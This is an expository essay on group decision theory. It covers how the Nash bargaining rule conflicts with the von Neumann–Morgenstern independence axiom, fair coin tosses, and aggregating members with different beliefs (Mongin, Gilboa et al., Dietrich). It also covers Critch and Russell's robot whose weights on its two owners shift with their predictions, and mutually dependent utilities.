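The Nash rule still violates independence when the members have unequal bargaining weights. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, it ranks a lottery with a 60% chance of Alice's preferred outcome above either certain outcome, and the same steps lead to the same contradiction. Independence is the only VNM axiom the rule violates among lotteries that leave nobody below the disagreement point, since ranking them by the product of expected gains is complete, transitive and continuous.

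The group could satisfy independence by computing the product of utilities for each final outcome and then taking the average. But the product is 0 whether Alice or Bob gets the prize, so the toss also scores 0, and the group has no reason to prefer it to giving either of them the prize outright. This method can also go against everyone's preferences, as when it ranks a certain (1, 1) above a toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4), although both people expect 2 from the toss.

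### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The economist Peter Diamond used the same case against Harsanyi's theorem decades earlier, in a short 1967 comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Peitler and Schlag date the objection to 1965, but the article they cite is about infinite streams of utility.

*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens. The government can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If it is indifferent about who gets the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between these two policies too. Many people would think the coin toss is better because it gives both citizens a chance.

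Peitler and Schlag agree with Diamond on the mathematics. Diamond concluded that independence is the wrong axiom for a group, while they conclude that the bargaining solutions are the wrong rules for a rational arbitrator.

At least one court has taken the fairness of lotteries seriously. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at the trial said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, "the fairest mode" of selection and one that guards against partiality. Epstein and Segal also mention that a lottery spares society from "playing God".

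Not all of these reasons conflict with independence. If a lottery prevents bribery, a group that satisfies the VNM axioms can value the reduction in bribery like any other outcome. The group has to give up the axiom only if it values an equal chance in itself, even when that chance changes nothing else.

### Flipping the coin again

If the coin lands heads and the group applies its rule afresh, it again has one prize and two people who want it, so it again prefers a toss to giving the prize to Alice. The same thing happens after every toss, and nobody ever gets the prize. If each toss carries a small fee, the group keeps paying it.

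Even a group that doesn't repeat the toss may abandon its plan in another way. An example from Epstein and Segal, told here with Alice and Bob, has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. The health adds 10 to the utility of whoever gets it. One unit of money adds 2 to a person's utility, and two units add 3 in total. The group maximizes the product of the two utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7.

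Now suppose Alice has won the health but the group hasn't yet handed out the money.

| Division of the money | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product | Product for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 12 | 2 | 24 | 14 × 14 = 196 |
| Both units to Bob | 10 | 3 | 30 | 12 × 15 = 180 |

If the group reapplies its rule, it gives Bob all the money, because 30 is more than 24. But if Alice and Bob know beforehand that the loser will always get the money, each expects only 6.5, so reapplying the rule leaves both worse off than the original plan.

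The last column shows the remedy that Epstein and Segal propose. The group still counts what each member would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for Alice and 12 for Bob. Adding these numbers to the members' current utilities before multiplying makes equal money the better choice again. The same method ends the repeated tossing, because with a single prize, letting Alice keep it scores (1 + 0) × (0 + 1) = 1, while tossing again scores 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4.

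This remedy requires the group to remember past lotteries and to keep to its plan when the loser asks for a fresh start. A group that maximizes an equal-weight sum doesn't need to do either. It divides the money equally after the toss because 12 + 2 is more than 10 + 3, and it has no reason to toss again. It can also use a coin to decide who gets the health, because the sum is the same either way. But if health were worth 10.1 to Alice, maximizing the sum would give it to her without a toss, whereas maximizing the product would raise her chance only to about 50.1%.

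### The case for keeping independence

Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, calls the axioms "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. One argument for this view is based on the possible results of the coin toss. Whichever way the coin lands, one person gets the prize and the other doesn't. If the group is indifferent between those two outcomes, the toss is certain to produce a result exactly as good as giving the prize to Alice, so it's hard to see where any extra value could come from.

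Harsanyi also replied directly to Diamond in 1975, arguing that even if randomness makes an allocation fairer, people's genes and life histories are already random. He asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Suppose a country must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. Before they were born, either could have had green eyes, so a rule that drafts the green-eyed person seems as random as a coin toss.

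Epstein and Segal accept that a natural lottery can replace an artificial one. If chance has already given everyone a fair draw, drawing again only repeats the lottery. They use this point against Harsanyi. Suppose doctors could swap organs between people at no cost or risk. When someone's kidney fails, society could leave the loss with that person, or draw lots and force the loser to take the failed kidney. A utilitarian who sees the final outcomes as equally good must be indifferent between these policies, but a group that respects the first draw would reject the swap.

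This case is awkward for Harsanyi, but Epstein and Segal's defence leaves open when the group should start counting past lotteries. Drafting by eye colour may be fair if the group starts counting before birth, but fairness requires a new lottery if it starts today. Anyone who would lose under one starting date can argue for the other.

Another way to keep the axiom is to deny that a bargaining solution expresses a preference. On this view, maximizing the product is a procedure for settling disputes, like a vote or an auction, and procedures don't have to satisfy the VNM axioms. For example, friends can toss a coin for the front seat without believing that the toss is better than either result.

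This seems to describe many groups correctly, but it doesn't give the group the single objective it wanted. If Alice and Bob run the procedure again at every decision, they again expect 6.5 instead of 7. If they run it once to choose a complete plan, they have to stick to it, which is also what opponents of independence recommend.

### The case for choosing a policy in advance

Scott Garrabrant, who writes about the theory of rational agents, defends the product rule as an account of rational preference and rejects independence outright. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which they would accept. In the invented numbers below, California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob.

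| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.6 | 8.4 | 21.8 |

If Boston and Atlanta are the only options, the couple choose Boston. When California is also possible, they plan to move to Atlanta if the California offer doesn't come. Independence forbids this reversal, because the chance of California is the same whether their fallback is Boston or Atlanta. The couple choose Atlanta as the fallback because they think Bob does so well in the likely case that Alice should get her way in the unlikely one.

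Suppose the offer falls through, and the couple can then switch to Boston for a penny. If they applied their rule afresh, they would pay, even though they could have had Boston for free by planning for it. Garrabrant answers that they don't want to switch, because they chose a policy for all the possible cases and still count the ones that didn't happen. Garrabrant adds that even a couple who never discussed the matter should follow the policy they would have chosen beforehand.

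The argument is more convincing for actual agreements than for imagined ones. If a couple made a plan, they have a promise to keep. Otherwise they must work out what they would have agreed to, which depends on how far back they imagine the discussion taking place. Bob may also say that he is giving up Boston in return for luck he never had.

Side payments would remove much of the conflict. If the couple could transfer utility one for one, they could move to Boston, where the total is 8, and Bob could compensate Alice until they had 5.5 and 2.5. Both would then be better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant assumes that Bob cannot compensate Alice in this way, which is plausible when they are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives.

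Bob also has a reason to put off the discussion, because he expects 8.4 if they plan ahead and 9.2 if they wait and then choose Boston. The couple may therefore disagree about when to decide. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) shows that this difficulty is general. Roughly, Myerson requires that nobody lose when the group decides before the uncertainty resolves instead of after. Among Pareto optimal rules that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet this requirement. The Nash solution is neither, so it must sometimes give a member a reason to delay. If the timing must make no difference to anyone, only utilitarian rules remain.

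A group that gives up independence can still satisfy a weaker condition. Epstein and Segal propose that if a group is indifferent between two options, it should also be indifferent between a lottery between them with odds of 2 to 1 and the same lottery with the odds reversed. They combine this with strong Pareto, continuity and a strict preference for fair coin tosses between options that the group ranks equally but its members don't. These conditions imply that the group maximizes a quadratic function of its members' utilities.

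With two members, the Nash product is quadratic in the probabilities and satisfies mixture symmetry, a weaker condition than independence. Mixture symmetry requires that if two outcomes rank equally, swapping their probabilities in a lottery doesn't change its rank. With three members, the Nash product can violate even this condition. Suppose Alice and Carol want X, Bob wants Y, and each gains 1 over the disagreement point from their preferred outcome and 0 from the other. The product is 0 for both X and Y, so they rank equally. But a lottery with a 2/3 chance of X and a 1/3 chance of Y scores 0.148, while swapping the probabilities lowers the score to 0.074.

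### Writing fairness into the outcome

A group could try to keep both the coin toss and the axiom by describing outcomes in more detail. "Alice gets the prize after a fair toss" may be better than "Alice gets the prize because the group chose her". The proof then fails at its first step, because the toss and the direct gift no longer lead to the same outcome. The group also has no reason to toss again, since Alice already won the prize fairly.

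The philosopher John Broome supports a version of this idea. According to Lazenby (2014), he holds that entering people's claims into a lottery gives those claims some "surrogate satisfaction", which can outweigh fairness in the final outcome. Lazenby disagrees and thinks the fairness of a lottery matters only when two options are equally fair in outcome.

If Alice and Bob themselves care about fairness, the finer descriptions fit Harsanyi's theorem too. Suppose a fair toss adds 0.1 to each person's utility, whoever wins, so the winner has 1.1 and the loser 0.1. With weights that add up to 1, the toss scores 0.6, and giving one person the prize directly scores that person's weight. The group strictly prefers the toss to either direct award unless one member has a weight of 0.6 or more. But if neither person cares how the group decides, both are indifferent between the two descriptions, and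 a group that isn't indifferent would violate Pareto indifference.

*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* argues that a chance of getting something can be worth more than the thing's value multiplied by the probability of getting it. Suppose a prize were worth 1 to each of two people, and a 50% chance of it were worth 0.6. Tossing a coin for the prize would then give a total utility of 1.2, while giving it to either person outright would give 1, so even a plain sum would favour the toss. On this account, the violation of the VNM axioms comes from the members' own preferences rather than from how the group combines them.

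If outcomes are described so finely that every difference creates a new one, no pattern of choices violates independence. People who break the axiom in Allais's example could then say that winning nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain. A sensible limit is to separate two outcomes only when somebody has a reason to care about the difference.

A fair toss probably meets that test, but Garrabrant's couple are a harder case because their choice also depends on how likely the California offer was. With the numbers above, they would choose Boston if the chance of California had been less than about 8%. So the description of living in Atlanta would have to include that probability as well as the fact that the offer fell through.

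The VNM axioms also require the group to rank every lottery over its outcomes, including lotteries that give one outcome for certain. If fairness is part of the outcome, some of these lotteries can't exist. For example, nobody can arrange in advance for Alice to be certain of winning a fair toss.

### Adding up gains over acceptable outcomes

Peitler and Schlag suggest a bargaining rule that satisfies the VNM axioms on each menu. They first remove every outcome that leaves a member below the disagreement point, since that member would refuse it. They then divide each member's gain by the largest gain that member could get from the remaining outcomes, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does, and maximize the sum of these fractions.

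In the earlier case with outcomes (90, 20), (40, 40) and (50, 0), both members had 30 without an agreement, and an equal-weight sum selected (90, 20), which left Bob with 20. Among the acceptable outcomes and lotteries, Alice can get at most 65 and Bob at most 40. Under the new rule, (40, 40) scores 10/35 + 1, or about 1.29, and the lottery that gives Alice 65 and Bob 30 scores 1, so the group chooses (40, 40).

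Peitler derives the rule from standard axioms and the requirement that randomizing over its actions should make a group neither better nor worse off. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, derives a closely related rule by keeping three of Nash's axioms and replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity. Baris's rule measures each member's best case over all feasible outcomes, including those that other members would refuse.

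When the frontier is a straight line between the members' best cases, every point on it has the same total. So if Alice and Bob both want one prize, the group is indifferent between giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob, and tossing a coin. This improves on fixed weights, which favour one person unless the weights exactly match the members' scales. Here the tie doesn't depend on anyone's scale, so the group can always break it with a coin.

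A small change in Bob's utility also breaks the tie. If Bob would get a benefit of 0.01 from Alice's having the prize, the sum always gives it to her, while the Nash solution gives her a 50.5% chance. The sum can also fail to benefit outnumbered members. When Alice and Carol want X, Bob wants Y and everyone gets 0 without an agreement, the sum chooses X by 2 to 1. Bob never falls below the disagreement point, but he may gain nothing from the agreement.

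### Giving up transitivity as well

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) weakens the axioms for both the members and the group. It drops independence and transitivity but keeps continuity, convexity and a technical symmetry condition. Convexity implies that a group that prefers p to both q and r also prefers p to any lottery between q and r.

If the group also satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats its members equally, the only remaining rule is pairwise utilitarianism. This rule compares two lotteries by considering one outcome drawn at random from each and a member picked at random. The group prefers the first lottery if that member is more likely to prefer the first outcome to the second than the second to the first.

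The example has 100 delegates and four budget proposals. Seventy delegates prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Proposal D loses heavily to both A and C. But no proposal beats a mixture of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. Against B, for example, A wins by 40 votes and C loses by 10, and these margins cancel when weighted by A's and C's shares of the mixture. The resulting budget gives 25% to education, 26.7% to transportation, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military.

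Brandl and Brandt answer the usual money-pump argument by pointing out that the group can choose this mixture and refuse all further exchanges. That works if the group controls its own options, but someone who could limit it to two proposals at a time could still get it to trade in a cycle.

The rule also doesn't depend on how strongly members feel. They must compare lotteries by how often each one produces the better outcome. A delegate who ranks the proposals A, B, C, D must therefore be indifferent between C and an even mixture of A and D, however good A is. If the group's preferences must also satisfy the VNM axioms, Brandl and Brandt find that their conditions can hold only when each member just sorts the options into good and bad. With at least four options, the only possible rule is then approval voting.

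Pairwise utilitarianism doesn't favour the fair toss either. With one person on each side, the margin is zero, so the group is indifferent between the toss and both of its results. With two against one, the majority always gets the result it prefers. Convexity rules out a strict preference for the toss, because a group that preferred the toss to both of its results would have to prefer it to every lottery between them, including the toss itself. The Nash solution does strictly prefer the toss, so it violates convexity, which is a much weaker requirement than independence.

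### Two conditions with the same name

Arrow called one condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and later writers gave the same name to one of Nash's axioms. Nash's axiom requires the group's choice to stay the same when options it didn't choose are removed. Arrow's condition requires that opinions about unavailable options not affect how the group ranks the available ones.

A rule can satisfy either condition without the other. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide, and the group normalizes their utilities over the menu and adds them. Every division ties, including giving everything to Alice. Now remove the divisions that give Bob more than 50 units. His range is half as large, so each of his units counts double, and the group gives him 50. Giving everything to Alice is still available but no longer ties for best, which violates Nash's condition. The rule satisfies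 Arrow's condition because it never uses opinions about unavailable options. Normalizing over all possible outcomes instead satisfies Nash's condition, because removing options doesn't change anyone's range. It violates Arrow's, because a new opinion about an unavailable outcome can change a member's range and so the group's ranking.

The table below compares the rules, assuming that the disagreement point is always available and, for the weighted sum and the egalitarian solution, that the utility scales are fixed before Arrow's condition is tested.

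| Rule | VNM axioms on each menu | Strictly prefers the fair toss | Nobody expects less than disagreement | Unaffected by rescaling one member's utility | Nash's condition | Arrow's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sum normalized over all possible outcomes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sum normalized over the menu | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
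| Sum normalized over acceptable outcomes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nash | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, two members | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Pairwise utilitarianism | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

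## When members hold different beliefs

The rules so far assume the odds of a lottery are known. But members of a group often disagree about facts as well as values. Two partners in a firm may want different things from it and also disagree about whether its next product will sell. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a person who meets axioms similar to VNM's acts as if maximizing expected utility under some personal set of probabilities. To meet Savage's axioms, a group therefore needs one set of probabilities as well as one utility function.

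### Why the group has to follow one member

If such a group must also respect every unanimous preference, then outside special cases it has to copy one member's beliefs and utility function. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) proves this, and also that no solution exists under strong Pareto. Even copying Alice fails then, because the group can't ignore Bob's preference when she is indifferent.

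The version in Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* needs only finitely many states of the world. The core of the argument is short with two members and two states. Suppose it will either rain or stay dry. Alice gives rain probability p_A, Bob gives it p_B, and the group gives it p. An option leads to outcome x if it rains and y if it stays dry.

1. **Add up expected utilities.** Pareto indifference forces the group's value for an option to be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities plus a constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem. This holds even though each of them uses their own probabilities.
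2. **Ignore the weather.** If an option leads to x whether or not it rains, the probabilities drop out. So the group's utility function is u(x) = w_A·u_A(x) + w_B·u_B(x), plus a constant.
3. **Change only what happens in the rain.** The group counts such a change at p times its effect on u, while Alice and Bob count it at p_A and p_B times its effect on their own utilities. So p·u(x) must equal w_A·p_A·u_A(x) + w_B·p_B·u_B(x), plus a constant.
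4. **Compare.** Unless one member's utility function is a rescaled version of the other's or of its opposite, the two expressions for the group's utility can agree only if w_A·(p − p_A) = 0 and w_B·(p − p_B) = 0. Anyone with a nonzero weight must therefore share the group's probability for rain. If Alice and Bob disagree about rain, at most one of them can have any weight.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, but Alice thinks the chance of rain is 90% and Bob thinks it is 10%. The weighted sum then counts Alice's tastes nine times as much as Bob's if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. No single utility function can change the weight on each person's tastes with the weather in this way.

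The exceptions arise when members agree on enough. If they share beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies. If they share tastes, the group can adopt those tastes and average the beliefs. Larger groups have other exceptions, such as when one member's utility function is a combination of the others'.

The group could also let its tastes depend on the weather. Mongin shows that this removes the impossibility but leaves the group without definite beliefs. A group that thinks rain and dry weather equally likely makes the same choices as one that thinks rain twice as likely as dry weather but halves every utility in the rain, so how likely a group thinks rain is can't be inferred from its preferences.

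### A duel that both sides want

The impossibility result depends on respecting every unanimous preference, but some unanimous preferences seem to be poor guides to what a group should do. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men who agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each has a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he loses and dies. Each is 85% sure of winning, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and he prefers to fight.

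Suppose two men both want to fight a duel, and each assigns utility 1 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to not fighting. The duel is worth fighting only for a man whose chance of winning is above 5/6, and two opponents can't both have such a chance. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. The men disagree about which result would be better and about which is more likely, and these disagreements offset each other so that both favor the duel.

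A unanimous preference normally gives the group a reason to think that an option serves everyone, but in the duel the group can tell that at least one man is wrong about his prospects, even if it can't tell which. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) hold that beliefs can be wrong but tastes cannot. They would count a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for every member. The duel fails this test. The 2004 paper concludes only that the men's agreement gives the group no reason to endorse the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

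A case with the same structure seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) describes a father who can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or eight years for whichever does better in the next school test. Each child's utility is the number of years they get. Each thinks they have only a one-third chance of coming first, so each expects 8/3 years from the contest and prefers the guaranteed three. Overruling them seems wrong and paternalistic, even though they can't both be right and the contest yields eight years in total instead of six.

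I am not sure how much the example proves, because the option the children prefer is also the equal one, which may explain its appeal. But Ceron and Vergopoulos offer a rule that handles both cases. It mixes the average of the members' own expected utilities with an expected utility based on a single group belief. With equal weights for the two people, the rule forbids the duel if the members' own expected utilities make up less than about 95% of the mixture, and favors funding both children if that share is more than 75%, so any share between those figures gives both results. The drawback is that the group no longer maximizes expected utility under one belief.

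### Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler limit Pareto indifference to options for which the members agree on all the relevant probabilities. If the uncertainty is fine-grained enough, this restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility function and its probabilities are each a linear combination of the members'. Further conditions make the weights positive.

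The result about utility is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result about beliefs is more surprising, since the condition doesn't cover questions on which members disagree. Its proof starts from an event E to which every member gives a probability of 1/2. Suppose the group prefers outcome x to outcome y. One bet pays x if E happens and y if it doesn't, and another pays y if E happens and x if it doesn't. Each member is indifferent between the bets, so the group must be too, which requires it to give E a probability of 1/2 as well. The rest of the proof extends this to all events, showing that the group's probability for an event is a linear function of the members' probabilities.

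Averaging the men's beliefs gives each an even chance of winning the duel. The men's average utility is −2 whoever wins, so the group prefers no duel. The restriction allows the group to go against the men's shared preference for the duel.

Agreement on a probability can hide a disagreement. Suppose one of three equally likely states, a, b and c, is the true one. Alice has learned that it isn't a, and Bob has learned that it isn't b. Both now give c a probability of 1/2, and so does the average of their beliefs, although their combined information makes c certain. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this problem complementary ignorance. Dietrich (2021) discusses it in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* and adds that people can also reach the same belief for contradictory reasons. For example, some may expect a policy to fail because they trust the government's advisers, who predict failure, while others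 may expect it to fail because they think the advisers predict success and are usually wrong.

Averaging beliefs also causes problems when new information arrives. Dietrich shows this with a duel that has three possible states. The first man's utilities are unchanged from the original duel, but the second man doesn't mind dying, so losing is worth 0 to him instead of −5.

 

| | First man is stronger and wins | Second man is stronger and wins | Second man has a better weapon and wins |
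|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's belief | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Now everyone learns that nobody has a better weapon. If the group updates its average belief by Bayes' rule, the first man's chance of winning becomes 0.83, and the duel has an expected value of 0.08 for the group. If the men update first and the group then averages their new beliefs, his chance is 0.72 and the expected value is −0.19. So the group's decision depends on whether it averages beliefs before or after the news, and it may abandon an earlier plan.

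Dietrich proves that, with at least three states and some mild conditions, only geometric averaging of beliefs avoids this. For each state, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the group's probabilities add up to 1. When Alice and Bob have each ruled out a different state, this method also makes c certain. But a member who wrongly assigns a state zero probability can rule it out for the whole group, and the results can depend on how finely the group divides up the states. Dietrich also has to weaken the Pareto condition further, so that it applies only when members share all their beliefs.

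Brandl keeps ordinary averaging and adds range-normalized utilities, which fixes the weights that the 2004 theorem leaves open. The main axiom requires that when a group is indifferent between two options, a new member's preference breaks the tie if that member's beliefs match the group's on everything relevant to those options.

Brandl's example shows why the beliefs have to match. Option f leads to a in one state and b in the other, while option g leads to c in both.

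| | Chance of first state | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bill | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Group | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

Ann is indifferent between f and g, and Bill prefers f, but the group chooses g. It does so because c is good for both of them, while f is good for both only if each is right about the state. The rule gives up strong Pareto to reach this sensible answer. It also weights everyone's beliefs equally, so a meteorologist has no more say about the chance of rain than anyone else.

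Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that what a group should believe depends on evidence, while how it should weigh its members' interests is an ethical question, and that a single theorem needn't answer both. Their Pareto condition applies only to gambles on events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability, such as whether a distant decimal digit of tomorrow's temperature will be even. This is enough to make the group's utility function a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, but the group has to find its probabilities some other way.

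### Members who reserve judgment

People who are unsure of the odds may decline to compare two options. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) represent each member's beliefs as a set of plausible probabilities. A member considers one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set.

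This can soften Mongin's result. Kurata and Nakamura cite earlier work by Eric Danan and colleagues, in which a group that satisfies the ordinary Pareto condition can give everyone positive weight as long as the members' sets share at least one probability. Kurata and Nakamura then add the condition that if no member considers X at least as good as Y, the group must not do so either.

The addition brings back near-dictatorship. Suppose a reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both 0. Both think the chance of Ann's good state is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, and at 0.2, Bob does. Neither therefore considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, so the group is not allowed to either. But the reform's total is −40 in both states, so an equal-weight sum favours the status quo at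 any probability. Ann and Bob's agreement is spurious because, although they have the same set of beliefs, each relies on a different part of it. In general, when tastes are diverse, either everyone with positive weight holds the same single probability, or only one member's tastes count.

Kurata and Nakamura avoid this by applying the condition only where members' tastes over the relevant outcomes agree. For every combination of probabilities that the members find plausible, the group's own set of plausible probabilities must then include some weighted average of them, so the group can't settle a dispute by discarding inconvenient beliefs.

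Uncertainty about tastes causes less trouble. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), the odds are known, but each member has a set of plausible utility functions. If all members are sure that one outcome is better than another, respecting silence requires only that the group's set contain a weighted sum for every combination of the members' utility functions, so no member has to be a dictator. In both papers, though, the group gives up completeness, the axiom that it can compare any two options, so it may be unable to choose when it has to.

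### Weights that shift with predictions

A group that plans for many possible observations can also respect its members' beliefs by letting those observations change the weights. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

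Alice and Bob can both do better than an even split by their own estimates. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of 20. Fixed weights can't produce this plan. If Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, the robot always splits the cake. If she has more, she always gets all of it, and if she has less, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to one of them, but however the robot breaks the tie, one of the two still expects at most 20.

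Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives the general rule. Before anyone observes anything, a Pareto optimal plan maximizes a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own beliefs. A member's expected utility is itself a sum over possible observations, in which each term is the probability that the member gives to the observation times the utility they expect after it. Since the plan can respond to each observation separately, it must maximize, after observation o,

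w_A·P_A(o)·E_A[u_A | o] + w_B·P_B(o)·E_B[u_B | o]

Here P_A(o) is the probability that Alice gave to o, and E_A[u_A | o] is the utility she expects after seeing o. The formula multiplies each member's starting weight by the probability that the member gave to what happened. If the members have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, so the formula is equivalent to using Harsanyi's fixed weights.

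Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives each of two observations a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives each 0.2.

| | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| After one observation | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 4 to 1 |
| After two observations | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 16 to 1 |

After ten such observations, the ratio would be about a million to one. Both members can welcome this arrangement at the start because each expects to predict better than the other. If the first observation has only two possible outcomes, each member expects to hold 68% of the total weight after it.

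These are the same shifting weights that ruled out a single utility function in the rain example. Critch shows that the plan is still optimal for an imaginary agent who thinks that either Alice is right about both facts and values or Bob is, and who updates on what it sees by Bayes' rule. But the plan is coherent in this sense only because the agent treats evidence about the world as evidence about whose wishes should count. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that shifts its weights in this way and studied its behaviour in a small test environment.

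### Overridden, or the loser of a fair bet?

After two observations, Bob still has about 6% of the total weight. His weight would fall to zero only if something happened that he had considered impossible. But a member with a small weight can still get nothing. When the cake is red, Bob gets his worst outcome even though an even split was available. If he could have had 10 without any agreement, he also ends up below the disagreement point. Before they saw the cake, he expected 27 and passed both tests.

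The same is true of someone who loses a coin toss, but people who toss a coin agree on the odds. No single belief about the cake's colour could make the bet look better than an even split to both Alice and Bob. If red has probability q, their expected utilities are 30q and 30(1 − q), which add to 30, while an even split gives them 40 in total. The cake bet therefore has the same structure as the duel, and the no-betting test would reject it too. Anyone who dismisses the duellists' agreement as spurious needs another reason to let predictions shift the weights.

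Consent is the best candidate. Adults may take risks with their own share of a cake, and if Bob understood and accepted the terms, he seems to have lost a fair bet. Critch also assumes that the members know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Without that assumption the bet looks less fair, since Bob may be betting against someone who has already seen the cake. And if a designer imposes the rule, Bob has made no bet. People with less access to information would then lose influence over questions of value because they predicted badly, which seems to override them.

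A group can refuse such bets by keeping its weights fixed. In the cake example, each member initially expects 7 fewer units of utility without the bets. If the group accepts them, it has to rely on the loser to keep to the agreement. Critch and Russell note that the plan's advantages depend on the members' willingness to uphold it once they know who has won.

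## When each agent adds the others' interests to its own objective

Each member of a group can also add the others' interests to its own objective. Parents already count their children's happiness as part of their own, and people who work separately can each agree to maximize a shared total of their utilities without letting anyone else decide for them.

### Utilities that depend on each other

Alice and Bob are having dinner together. Each enjoys their own food, and each is happier when the other is happy. Call what Alice gets from her own meal her personal utility, p_A, and call her utility with her concern for Bob included her full utility, u_A. If each adds half of the other's full utility to their own personal utility, then

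u_A = p_A + ½u_B

u_B = p_B + ½u_A

Suppose Alice's food gets better by 1 unit. Bob's full utility rises by 1/2 because hers has risen, hers rises by another 1/4 because his has, and so on. The steps shrink fast enough to have finite totals, which are 4/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob. Solving the two equations together gives the same answer. If Alice gives Bob's utility a share a, and Bob gives hers a share b, the solution is

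u_A = (p_A + a·p_B)/(1 − ab)

u_B = (p_B + b·p_A)/(1 − ab)

Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, solve the same problem for any number of people. Put the shares in a square table C, where row i lists how much member i cares about each of the others. Full utilities then satisfy u = p + Cu, and if the shares are small enough the solution is

u = (I − C)⁻¹p

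where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

If agents add too large a share of each other's utility to their own, the equations no longer have a meaningful solution. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects examples in which two people feel the same way about each other.

| Each person's full utility | Solution |
|---|---|
| 1 plus the other's | None, since each would have to be 1 higher than the other |
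| The square root of the other's | Both have 0, or both have 1 |
| Own personal utility plus twice the other's | Minus one third of own personal utility, minus two thirds of the other's |

The last solution is unique but absurd, because it implies that these people, who enjoy their own food and love each other, both become worse off when either gets a better meal. If two lovers care only about each other's happiness, their equations require only that their utilities be equal, so any shared level of utility is a solution.

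For two people, Heifetz and colleagues require ab to be less than 1, where a is the weight Alice gives Bob's utility and b is the weight he gives hers. Alice may count Bob's utility double as long as he counts hers at less than half. She may also love Bob while he hates her, however strongly each feels, because ab is then negative. The condition doesn't depend on the scale of either person's utility. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten divides a by ten and multiplies b by ten, so the product stays the same.

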